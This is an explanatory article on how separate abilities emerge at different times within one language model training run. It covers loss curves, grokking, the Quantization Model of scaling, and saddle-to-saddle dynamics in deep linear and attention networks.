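# How several abilities emerge during one training run, and how to tell them apart in training curves

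## Training curves and what it means for an ability to emerge

An ability emerges during training when a neural network that could not do a task becomes able to do it. A language model gains many abilities at different times in a single training run, some of them abruptly. Yet the curve that engineers usually watch, the average prediction error over all the data, falls smoothly. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) treat a trained model as a snapshot of a process, and want researchers to ask why a behaviour developed as well as what the finished model does. To do that, researchers have to recover the separate changes from the records of the run.

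### What happens in a training run

A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It reads text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts all the weights slightly, each in the direction that makes the actual next token more likely. Each update uses a batch of text and is called a step. EleutherAI's Pythia models, an open family used in many studies of training, were each trained for 143,000 steps of about two million tokens, or roughly 300 billion tokens in all.

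The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and the usual training curve shows the average over N tokens:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(correct token | the tokens before it)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens spreads its probability about evenly, so its loss starts near 10.8. The formula p = exp(−loss) converts a loss back to a probability, so a loss of 2.2 means that the correct token typically got about 11%. Perplexity, exp(loss), is the same quantity on another scale. At a loss of 2.2 it is about nine, as if the model were choosing at random among nine tokens.

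The aggregate loss is the average loss over all the data. Engineers can forecast it fairly well from the model's size and the amount of training, using formulas called scaling laws. But it combines very different kinds of text, so a large improvement on one rare kind can barely change it. Du, Zeng and colleagues point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that different documents have different losses, and that the loss on a particular question is not the same as the loss on the whole corpus.

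To study a run afterwards, researchers need checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's weights. Pythia has 154 per run: one at the start, one at each power of two up to step 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) describes a run with checkpoints at steps 100, 350, 1,250 and so on up to 30,800, closer together near the beginning. The paper tests grammar with 1,000 pairs of sentences per category, each with one grammatical sentence and one ungrammatical one. The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the lower perplexity. At the beginning of training, there is generally no gap between the two perplexities. In this field, an "ability" is roughly something a model can do that a stated test can measure. Papers also call it a "capability" or "skill".

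Two runs with the same settings but different seeds produce different models. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. An ability that emerges in one run may emerge earlier, later or not at all in the other.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from stacked layers that each contain several attention heads. For every token, a head distributes a fixed amount of weight over that token and the ones before it, and passes along information from them in those proportions. Early in training, most heads spread this weight almost evenly. Later, many of them specialise. One may always put its weight on the previous token, while another, called an induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Changes like these are one possible cause of a change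 in the model's behaviour.

### Emergence across sizes and emergence over time

The better-known use of "emergence" concerns model size rather than training time. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that, they argue, nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. Their graphs run from small models to large ones, and each point is a separate model. On a test of short additions, subtractions and multiplications, for example, the GPT-3 models score close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters (weights), and the LaMDA models until the one with 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 stayed at chance, and scores rose above chance only with PaLM, which has 540 billion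 parameters. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, compare the competing definitions and find this one the most used in academic work.

The second use follows one training run through time, with the model's size fixed. In this sense, emergence is the change from an ability being absent to being present during training. Its onset is the estimated step or token count at which the ability first meets a stated criterion. A transition, also called a "breakthrough" or "phase change", is a change in behaviour or inside the network that takes up only a small part of the run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) covers both uses by defining an ability as a score computed over a sequence of models. The sequence can run over size, training time or something else, and a claim about emergence changes if a different sequence is used.

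Emergence with model size is different from emergence during training, though the two are easy to confuse because larger models and longer training both lower the loss. A jump on a plot of scores against model size doesn't show how any of the models improved during training. If a small model fails a test and a large one passes, the large one may have improved slowly over half its run or within a thousand steps, and its final score would be the same. Other things also vary with size. Wei and colleagues warn that no single number captures scale (Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but used similar training compute) and that better data can lower the size at which an ability appears.

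A half-trained large model also differs from a small model that has finished training. Training programs usually take big steps early on and shrink them on a schedule that reaches its minimum at the planned end of the run, so a checkpoint from the middle hasn't had the small steps at the end. For this reason, Du and colleagues followed three large runs but also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, each with a schedule matched to its own number of training tokens.

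Both kinds of stand-in, smaller models and earlier checkpoints, can miss about half of what a final model memorises. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested how well they predict which training passages the finished 12-billion-parameter Pythia model can continue word for word. A finished 1-billion-parameter model had memorised 51% of those passages. A checkpoint of the 12-billion-parameter model from about a sixth of the way through training had memorised 50% of the passages on which the two could be compared. The final model had also memorised nearly every passage that the stand-ins had, so finding a passage memorised in a stand-in was good evidence that the final model would memorise it, but not finding it was very weak evidence that the final model wouldn't.

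Loss is a partial guide to when an ability emerges. Du and colleagues plotted test scores against loss for checkpoints of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, and the points from all three fell on the same curve. On four of the twelve test sets, two of examination questions and two of mathematical word problems, every model scored at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then its score began to rise. The 28 separately trained models fitted the same pattern. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) had already reported a similar result for Meta's OPT models, which made similar predictions at equal perplexity across sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters.

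A larger model does not always behave like a smaller one trained for longer, so evidence about model size can't always stand in for evidence about training time, or the reverse. Du and colleagues' result depends on holding the training text, tokenization and architecture fixed. Xia and colleagues also found a stage of training that their smallest model never reaches. All their models at first assign increasing probability to a kind of fluent but nonsensical text. The larger ones later assign it less, but the 125-million-parameter model does not, so studying that model's entire run would not reveal the later stage.

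Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They followed Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes solved it, while some runs of the smaller models never did. Successful runs began solving it at points scattered across training, though larger models started earlier on average. In the run they plot in detail, the probability of the right answer stayed very small, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

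In a plot with one finished model per size, a small run that happened to fail beside a large one that succeeded can therefore look like evidence of a size threshold, even though part of the difference may come from the random seed. Baherwani and colleagues use a single prompt per task in their main experiments, which shows precisely when each ability emerges but makes the abilities very narrow. They report that their findings also hold with several prompts.

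### Grokking

The best-known late transition within a run is grokking. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small two-layer transformer on tables of operations such as division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round at 97 as hours on a clock do at 12. The network was trained on half of the equations, with every number replaced by a meaningless symbol, and had to fill in the other half. It got almost all the training equations right in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out equations barely improved until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only close to step 1,000,000. Anyone who stopped the run at step 10,000 would have concluded that the network had memorised its examples without finding a rule.

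That run is an extreme case, because Power and colleagues chose its settings to show how late the change can come. The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On another of their tables, when the network was trained on only 25–30% of the entries, removing another percentage point lengthened the typical wait by 40–50%. With plenty of data, the training and held-out curves rise roughly together. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in the arithmetic problems where it was first seen.

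It is less clear how much of this applies to large language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that nobody has shown the quantitative results to transfer directly to large-scale pretraining, which differs in dataset size and number of passes over the data, among other things. Grokking in the strict sense also requires a model that has already fitted its training data. Du and colleagues observe that language models usually haven't fitted their whole corpus, but suggest that a model might still have fitted one pattern within it, such as addition. The safer conclusion is that a long flat stretch in a test score is poor evidence that the score won't improve later.

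### Between two tests

That matters to evaluators, who test models for useful or dangerous abilities, often during training. Barez and colleagues argue that if an ability can appear after a small amount of further training, tests on intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model. Checkpoints can also be too far apart to show how an ability formed. Du and colleagues saved one about every 43 billion tokens, but in the models Barez and colleagues describe, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. With Du and colleagues' spacing, the first checkpoint after the start would already contain induction heads, and tests on the saved checkpoints could not show whether they had formed suddenly or gradually.

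An evaluator with checkpoints and training curves has to work out how many changes took place, when each one happened, and whether a jump in a curve comes from a change in the model or from the way the score is calculated.

Counting the abilities a network learns is easy only when the researchers built the task themselves, because ordinary text doesn't come with a list of the rules to be learned. Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to compute sixteen output bits, each of which depended on three input bits. The loss alternated between plateaus and sudden drops. When they split the loss by output bit, the drops matched the moments when the network learned the rule for a single bit.

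The date assigned to a change can depend heavily on the criterion used. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) counts a task as acquired once accuracy reaches 50% and stays there for three checkpoints in a row. By that rule, onsets ranged from step 100 to step 56,000 across tasks, difficulty levels and model sizes. The log-probability of the right answer passed its halfway mark 3 to 15 times earlier, when accuracy was typically between 0 and 15%. Both dates are correct for what they measure, but the model still can't do the task at the earlier one.

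A test that gives credit only for completely correct answers can make slow improvement look like a sudden jump, and critics have argued that this explains many reported cases of emergence. Zhao points out that a real change in the model and an artefact of the scoring can occur together. A network may gradually learn the pieces of a skill and then combine them into a new mechanism, while a pass-or-fail score shows only the last step. The shape of the score curve isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

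## How many separate jumps add up to a smooth loss curve

A network can gain its abilities in sudden steps while its aggregate loss falls smoothly, as long as the steps come at different times and most of them are small. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) formalized this idea in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, where they derived the shape of the aggregate curve from how often each ability is useful and how long it takes to learn.

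### The Quantization Model

The model rests on three hypotheses. The first is that a task like predicting text breaks down into indivisible units of knowledge or skill, such as recalling a fact or continuing a numerical sequence. Michaud and colleagues call these units quanta, after Max Planck's packets of energy, and a network either has a quantum or lacks it. The second is that some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and that a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. Its loss then depends only on how many it has learned. The third is that the frequencies with which examples call on the quanta follow a power law. If k is a quantum's rank, counting from the most used, the chance that a random example needs it is

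p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive number that sets how quickly the frequencies fall. The term ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all ranks, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that each example needs exactly one quantum, and that the loss on the example is b before the network learns that quantum and a afterwards. A network with the first n quanta still pays the extra b − a on every example that needs a later one, so its average loss is

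L_n = a + (b − a) Σ p_k (summed over k > n) ≈ a + (b − a) n^−α / (α ζ(α+1))

The last step replaces the sum with an integral. The integral of k^−(α+1) from n to infinity is n^−α/α, so the loss above the floor a falls as n^−α. The result doesn't depend much on a and b being the same for every quantum. When Michaud and colleagues let rarer quanta start from a higher loss, they got the same power law with a small logarithmic correction.

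A curve over training time needs one more assumption, which is that the time to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p_k. The reasoning is that a skill needed in half as many examples contributes half as much to the average update. If the first quantum takes T steps, the kth takes T·k^(α+1), counted from the start of training. By step S the network has learned n = (S/T)^(1/(α+1)) quanta. Putting this n into n^−α gives

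L − a ∝ S^−α/(α+1)

With α = 0.4 the exponent is about 0.29, so doubling the length of training removes about 18% of the loss above the floor.

Similar arguments give the exponents for model size and data. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the loss above the floor falls with model size as N^−α. If learning a quantum takes some minimum number of examples, the exponent for the amount of data is α/(α+1), the same as for time. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the argument to repeated training on a limited corpus. Repeated passes don't add new rare skills, so the number of parameters and the amount of distinct text together limit how many quanta the model can learn.

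### When a jump is visible

Suppose α = 0.4 and there are infinitely many types of yes/no question, each requiring its own skill. Until a network learns the skill for a type, it can only guess, so its loss on those questions is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Learning the skill reduces that loss to zero. Since ζ(1.4) is about 3.11, learning skill k lowers the aggregate loss by 0.69 × k^−1.4 / 3.11. The network learns skill k at time k^1.4, if the first skill takes one unit of time.

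| Skill | Share of questions that need it | Drop in aggregate loss (nats) | Drop as a share of the loss just before | Time learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 32% | 0.22 | 32% | 1 |
| 10th | 1.3% | 0.009 | 4% | 25 |
| 100th | 0.05% | 0.0004 | 0.4% | 630 |

The first jump is obvious in the loss curve. The hundredth is just as sudden on the questions it affects, but it disappears in the average, partly because of noise. When the loss is measured on batches of 20,000 questions, chance variation in which questions come up typically moves a batch's loss by about 0.002 nats. The tenth jump is about four times that size, and the hundredth is about a fifth of it.

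Using the same test questions at every checkpoint removes this noise, but late drops also overlap. A real network takes time to learn a skill even when the change looks abrupt. If each drop lasts a tenth as long as the training before it, the hundredth drop lasts 63 time units. By then the network learns a new skill about every nine units, so roughly seven drops are under way at once.

The nth jump removes about α/n of the remaining loss, so the curve gets smoother as training goes on. This smoothing depends on skill frequencies following a power law. If each skill were instead half as common as the one before and took twice as long to learn, every jump would halve the remaining loss, and the staircase would never smooth out on logarithmic axes.

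Barez and colleagues conclude that most transitions are too small to find in the slope of the aggregate loss, so a steady slope is not evidence that none occurred. Even the formation of induction heads, one of the clearest transitions in language models, produces only a small bump.

A smooth power law isn't evidence for hidden jumps either. If the loss on each type of question shrank exponentially from the first step, at a rate proportional to p_k, with no plateau or sudden drop, the aggregate loss would still fall as S^−α/(α+1). Researchers have to look at each skill separately to find out whether the jumps exist.

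### Tests on tasks with known skills

Michaud and colleagues built a task, multitask sparse parity, in which they knew all the skills in advance. Each input is a string of 500 control bits and 100 task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and its position determines which of 500 subtasks the network must do. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three task bits, and the right answer is their parity, which is 0 if an even number of them are on and 1 if an odd number are. The network has to learn from examples which three bits each subtask uses.

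The subtask frequencies followed the power law with α = 0.4. The most common subtask made up about a third of the data, while the rarest appeared about once in a batch of 20,000. The networks were small, with one hidden layer, and trained for 200,000 steps.

The loss on each subtask stayed flat, dropped quickly, then levelled off near zero. The drops came at different times, generally earlier for more frequent subtasks, and the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly as a power law. Jumps also appeared when Michaud and colleagues varied the amount of training data. The network learned each subtask only once the amount of data passed a rough threshold.

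However, learning time grew as p_k^−0.81 instead of p_k^−1, so rare subtasks took less time to learn than the theory predicts. The aggregate loss fell with an exponent of about 0.45, well above the predicted 0.29. Using −0.81 in the derivation raises the prediction only to about 0.35. Some of the remaining gap probably arises because there were only 500 subtasks, while the theory assumes infinitely many.

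In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trace the timing problem to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. They trained a network on two parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other, using Adam, a popular optimizer that rescales the update to each weight. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn. In a simplified model of training with plain gradient descent, learning time was roughly inversely proportional to a task's frequency (1/p_k). With an optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient, the rarer task took about twice as long however rare it was, and Adam fell in between.

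If each additional skill takes the same extra time to learn, the time exponent becomes α instead of α/(α+1), or 0.4 instead of 0.29 in the example above. Liu and colleagues reran the task with 500 subtasks under several Adam settings, and the best settings tended to give exponents between the two predictions. So the 1/p_k assumption looks wrong for the optimizers people use in practice. This error affects only when the jumps happen, because the size of each jump depends only on how often the skill is needed. With equal learning times, the hundredth skill in the table would arrive at time 100 instead of 630.

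Published scaling laws don't show which version is better. DeepMind's Chinchilla study fitted exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for training data. From the first, the Quantization Model predicts 0.25 for the second. But Liu and colleagues cite a replication that got 0.37 for training data from the same results, which is closer to the equal exponents their alternative predicts. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents across many earlier studies and judged the results too messy to support or contradict their model.

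Other work gives the basic mechanism a firmer mathematical basis. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) gives formulas for the loss on multitask sparse parity as a function of training time, data, parameters and computing power, including the constants in front of the power laws. In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) analyse a two-layer "student" network that learns to imitate a "teacher" network with many neurons of unequal importance. They prove that the student learns each of the teacher's neurons abruptly, at a time they can calculate. When the neurons' importance follows a power law, these abrupt changes add up to a smooth power law in the total error. The proof shows that the mechanism can work in a real learning algorithm, though two-layer networks are much simpler than transformers.

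In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) measured how much averaging across tasks smooths the loss curve. They trained a network on 64 parity tasks of two bits each, at different frequencies. The fall in the aggregate loss was 22.6 times broader than the typical fall on a single task. The network generally learned more frequent tasks first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. This is a fair test of frequency alone because the tasks were about equally complex. In their version of the theory, the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency, and the difficulty depends on what the network has already learned.

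They also tested examples that need two quanta. Each of 32 tasks combined its own parity with a parity shared by all the tasks, using the logical operation NAND, whose output is 0 only if both inputs are 1. In the task they plot, the network learned the task's own parity first, and the loss dropped to half a bit. It stayed there until the network learned the shared parity, then dropped to nearly zero. Half a bit is the expected loss for a network that has learned only the task's own parity. Half the time, that parity is 0, so the answer is 1 whatever the shared parity is. The other half of the time, the answer depends on the shared parity, so the network has to guess, and its loss is one bit.

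### Tests on language models

Borrowing terms from genetics, Michaud and colleagues call an example monogenic if the model's performance on it depends on a single quantum, and polygenic if it depends on several. All the examples in multitask sparse parity are monogenic. The loss on a polygenic example should fall in several steps, and with enough steps it will look gradual.

To see which kind is more common in ordinary text, they measured the losses of Pythia models of different sizes on about ten million tokens. The loss dropped at one particular model size on some tokens but improved at several sizes on most, so most tokens would have to be polygenic if the hypothesis is right. These curves show loss against model size, so they are only indirect evidence about what happens within a training run.

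The distribution of losses didn't match the simplest version of the quanta model either. If every token needed one quantum and all quanta had the same before-and-after losses, a language model's losses would form two clumps, one for tokens whose quantum it has learned and one for the rest. In Pythia, losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them. But the other losses didn't form a second clump, and most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits, where the model gave the correct token a probability between 3% and 0.1%. This rules out the simplest version for language but not quanta themselves, because tokens that need several quanta, or quanta with different starting losses, would produce losses between the two clumps.

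That flexibility also weakens the hypothesis. Almost any curve can fit it, because a sudden drop counts as a monogenic token and a gradual decline as a polygenic one. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They add that some of the sudden drops could be noise, since they had only one training run for each model size.

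The numerical checks are also loose. Across the first six Pythia models, loss falls with size at an exponent of 0.083, and the seventh doesn't fit the trend. If α is 0.083, quantum frequencies should fall as k^−1.083. Michaud and colleagues estimated the frequencies by grouping tokens with similar gradients and got an exponent of 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. On sparse parity, where the true exponent was 1.4, the same method gave about 1.1, so the rough agreement on language is weak evidence. The derivation also implies a time exponent of about 0.077, but Michaud and colleagues measured exponents between 0.037 and 0.06 in the training curves.

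Taken at face value, an α of 0.083 means that language has a very long tail of skills. Even the most frequently used quantum would matter for only about 8% of tokens. To halve the loss above the floor, a model would have to learn about 4,200 times as many quanta, compared with about six times as many when α is 0.4. Almost none of the jumps from learning individual quanta could be visible in an aggregate loss curve.

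By far the largest test on language comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They used more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of training text. For the main run, of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they recorded the loss on individual validation tokens at successive checkpoints and fitted an S-shaped curve to each one:

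loss(t) ≈ final loss + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))]

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. Δ is the size of the drop, λ is its steepness, and τ is its midpoint, which serves as the token's learning time. In three runs with different seeds, the loss on each plotted token dropped at similar times, which suggests that the timing depends more on the text than on chance.

To test whether the shapes of the drops or their timing explain the aggregate curve, Wang and colleagues then replaced every drop with a single average shape and kept only the distribution of learning times. This closely reproduced the slope of the aggregate loss. The learning times roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and a long tail learned late. The Quantization Model predicts the same pattern. In the worked example above, the share of questions the network masters around time t falls as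 t^−1.29. Wang and colleagues' result also held across 50 runs with different amounts of data and 60 with different model sizes.

This is good evidence that staggered timing produces the smooth curve in real language models, but much weaker evidence that the individual changes are indivisible. The fit gives every token exactly one learning time, even if its loss fell in three steps, and it can match a slow decline with a small λ. Wang and colleagues say they use the S-curve to pick out the main drop, and don't claim that learning follows it exactly. So their result is compatible with the Pythia finding that most tokens improve more than once.

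The learning times do contain useful information, however. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues estimated them from a reference run of a 290-million-parameter model and identified the training samples with the most tokens due to be learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They resumed training from step 2,000 with more of those samples and fewer of the samples that had few such tokens. The validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture.

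None of these results justifies the assumption that quanta are independent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the Quantization Model for treating skills as separate contributions that add up, when some skills build on others. It also points out that the quanta researchers recover from trained models often don't correspond to skills a person would recognise. Michaud and colleagues had already suggested that a hierarchy of dependencies might be more realistic than a list ordered by frequency. In a hierarchy, a network can learn a common skill late because it first needs a rarer one, so frequency alone no longer determines the order of the jumps.

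## Why abilities are learned one after another

The Quantization Model assumes that a network learns each skill suddenly, and the most useful skills first. Both assumptions follow from the equations of gradient descent in the deep linear network, which is simple enough to solve exactly. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli derived the solution in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) and used it in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) to explain why networks learn broad categories before narrow ones.

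### Plateaus and drops in a deep linear network

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix, then the result by another. A network with a single matrix could compute the same function, but the deep network learns differently because its predictions depend on products of weights.

In an example from Saxe and colleagues, a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, such as whether each can move, fly or swim. Singular value decomposition splits the correlations between items and properties into separate patterns called modes. One mode distinguishes the animals from the plants, another the canary from the salmon, and another the oak from the rose. Each mode has a strength s, which is larger the more of the data it explains, so the animal–plant mode is stronger than the other two.

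Let a and b be the weights that carry one mode through the first and second layers. Their product u = ab measures how much of the mode the network has learned, and learning is complete when u = s. Gradient descent on the squared error ½(s − ab)² changes a at a rate proportional to b(s − u), and b at a rate proportional to a(s − u). If a and b start equal they stay equal, and the product obeys

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

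where τ is a unit of time that gets shorter as the learning rate rises.

The factor s − u is the remaining error, and it slows learning near the end. The factor u slows learning at the start, because each weight's gradient contains the other weight, and both are tiny. With s = 4 and u = 0.001, u grows at a rate of 0.008 per τ. When u reaches 2, it grows a thousand times faster. So the network learns slowest when its error is largest, which produces a plateau followed by a drop.

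The solution is an S-curve. If u starts at u₀, it reaches half its final value at

t = (τ/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

Apart from the logarithm, this time is inversely proportional to s, so the network learns strong modes first. The derivation assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and that the initial weights are small, so that each mode develops independently of the others. For u₀ = 0.001 the formula gives these times:

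| Strength of the mode | Half learned at | Rises from 10% to 90% between |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 τ | 0.76 and 1.31 τ |
| 3 | 1.33 τ | 0.97 and 1.70 τ |
| 2 | 1.90 τ | 1.35 and 2.45 τ |
| 1 | 3.45 τ | 2.35 and 4.55 τ |

If the data contain only modes of strength 4, 2 and 1, the network learns 90% of the strongest mode before it reaches 10% of the next, and the total error falls in three recognisable stages. If the data also contain a mode of strength 3, the network begins to learn it when the strongest mode is less than half learned. The fall in total error then speeds up once and tapers off, without speeding up again as the network learns the mode of strength 3. Saving more checkpoints would not separate the two changes in the aggregate loss.

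The overlap depends on the size of the initial weights. If u₀ is a billionth instead of a thousandth, the mode of strength 4 rises between 2.49 and 3.04 τ and the mode of strength 3 rises between 3.27 and 4.00 τ, so the two rises no longer overlap. Smaller initial weights lengthen the plateaus but don't change how long each rise takes.

All of this depends on the network having depth. In a network with a single matrix, a mode moves towards its final strength at a rate proportional to the remaining error, with no factor of u. There is therefore no plateau, and every mode reaches the half-way point at about 0.69 τ, regardless of its final strength.

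Learning in stages can also make a network temporarily worse at something. In the example, the deep network's estimate that a salmon can fly rises and then falls. Learning the animal–plant mode raises it, because one of the two animals in the data flies. The network corrects this mistake only when it learns the weaker mode that separates the canary from the salmon. Saxe and colleagues prove that the single-matrix network never makes such errors. A test score can therefore dip during training because the network is learning something broader, not because it has lost an ability.

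### Predicting later skills from the first

*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* applies the same equation to multitask sparse parity. In the model, each skill is a ready-made function, and training only scales it up through a product of two weights. The strength of each skill follows an S-curve whose speed is proportional to the skill's frequency, p_k. If all the skills start equally weak, the time to learn one is proportional to 1/p_k, as assumed in the Quantization Model.

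A real network learns more slowly because it has to learn which three bits each skill depends on. The paper accounts for this delay with one constant, fitted to a network that learned just one skill. That network took about 22 times as long as the model with the ready-made function. The researchers then used the same constant to predict when each of five skills would emerge in a two-layer network trained on all five.

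The frequency of the kth skill was proportional to k^−1.6, so the fifth skill should appear after about 13 times as much training as the first. The predicted curves matched the measured ones well, and a transformer gave an equivalent result. This is stronger evidence than fitting an S-curve to each skill after the fact, because the calibration didn't use the later four skills. However, the task suits the model unusually well, because no skill can help or hinder another.

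### Saddle points in non-linear networks

A deep linear network with small initial weights starts close to the point where all its weights are zero. This is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions. The network moves slowly near it, speeds up as it escapes, and may slow down again near another saddle. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

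Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, prove two general results about networks built from repeated units, which can be neurons, convolutional kernels (small filters that slide over an image) or attention heads. First, if a narrow network has stopped learning because its gradient is zero, copying one of its units and splitting the original's output weight between the two produces a wider network that computes the same function and also has zero gradient. A wide network therefore has stopping points corresponding to those of every narrower one. Second, two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical during training. A wide network with such units behaves like a narrower one until something makes their weights differ.

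These results cover deep networks and any training data. They show that the stopping points exist and that paths connect them, but not that training follows those paths. Zhang and colleagues analyse that question only for two-layer networks, where they find that the cause of training following the paths depends on how a unit's output varies with its incoming weights.

If the dependence is linear, as in the deep linear network, the weights of all the units grow exponentially along the strongest direction in the data and soon line up with it, so the data determine the order of learning. If the dependence is quadratic, as in a simplified attention head whose key weights multiply its query weights, the random initial weights determine the order, because a unit that starts slightly ahead ends up far ahead of the others.

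The equation dv/dt = v² shows why abilities are learned one after another. If two units grow according to this equation from 0.002 and 0.001, the second is still only about 0.002 when the first reaches 1. With exponential growth, dv/dt = v, the second would be at 0.5 by then.

Zhang and colleagues derive this separation for the escape from the first saddle. For later escapes, they rely on a less formal version of the argument and on simulations. The simulations matched two predictions. Adding attention heads shortened the plateaus because it made the largest initial weights closer in size, while adding neurons to a linear network had little effect. When all the directions in the data were made equally strong, the linear network lost every plateau except the first, but the attention model kept its plateaus.

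Two equally important features can still emerge at different times if attention heads have to learn them. Their order may also change with the random seed, which would not happen if the data alone determined the order.

In this theory, each drop in the loss occurs when the network starts using one or a few more units. Zhang and colleagues count a solution as simpler if it needs fewer units, so the network learns simple solutions first. But a unit isn't the same as an ability. The animal–plant mode changes the predictions for all four items at once, and a measurable ability may need several units.

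Two-layer networks that use the tanh function, which flattens out for large inputs, are also an exception to the theory. They begin like a linear network, with all their units lining up, but lined-up tanh units don't generally behave like a single unit, so nothing guides the network towards the next saddle. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) proves results about the escape from the first saddle in deep networks with ReLU, a common function that sets negative values to zero. It suggests, but does not prove, that a whole sequence of saddles follows.

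### Alternating Gradient Flows

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, use the saddle-to-saddle picture to calculate the order, timing and size of the drops in loss in two-layer networks. They divide the hidden neurons into active ones, which contribute to the output, and dormant ones, whose weights are still close to zero.

During a plateau, the active neurons have settled, so the network's error on each example stays constant. Each dormant neuron gradually turns toward the direction that best matches this error, and grows faster the better the match. The first to reach a threshold size becomes active. All the active neurons then adjust together until the loss stops falling. This leaves a new pattern of errors for the dormant neurons to match, and the cycle repeats.

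Kunin and colleagues prove that, in the limit where the initial weights shrink to zero, the procedure gives the right sequence for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own pair of weights. The equivalent claim for fully connected linear networks is a conjecture, which their simulations support.

Kunin and colleagues also used the procedure to study modular addition, a task similar to those in grokking experiments. Networks trained on it often represent numbers as combinations of waves. The researchers encoded each number as a shifted copy of one pattern, made of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the strongest wave first and the weakest last, as the procedure predicted. In their formula, the minimum time before the network learns a wave is inversely proportional to the cube of the wave's strength, so halving the strength makes that minimum eight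 times as long, other things being equal. In the deep linear network, halving a mode's strength only roughly doubles its learning time.

This explains the order in which the features appear, but not grokking. The network trained on every possible pair of numbers, so there were no held-out examples on which it could improve late.

### The domino effect

So far, each skill has had its own learning time, set by its strength or frequency. In practice, learning one skill can also delay another. Liu and colleagues saw this with two parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The network began to improve quickly on the rarer task only after it had finished learning the common one. They call this the domino effect and identify two causes, unequal frequency and dependence between tasks.

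Unequal frequency has this effect because of how some optimizers handle gradients. SignGD uses only the sign of each weight's gradient, so it moves every weight by the same amount. As long as the common task has a much larger gradient, it determines the direction for almost every weight. Once the network has learned the common task, that task's gradient nearly vanishes, and the rarer task determines the directions. Plain gradient descent follows the sum of the two gradients, so the network makes slow progress on the rarer task from the beginning.

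Liu and colleagues use a simple model of this in which the speed of learning a task equals its share of the total gradient. If two tasks have frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, the rarer one starts at about a tenth of full speed and reaches full speed when the common one is complete. The full model has another constant for updates that help neither task. In simulations with more tasks, the domino effect was clear only when frequencies fell steeply from one task to the next, and only for the first few tasks. In other cases, the learning curves were smoother.

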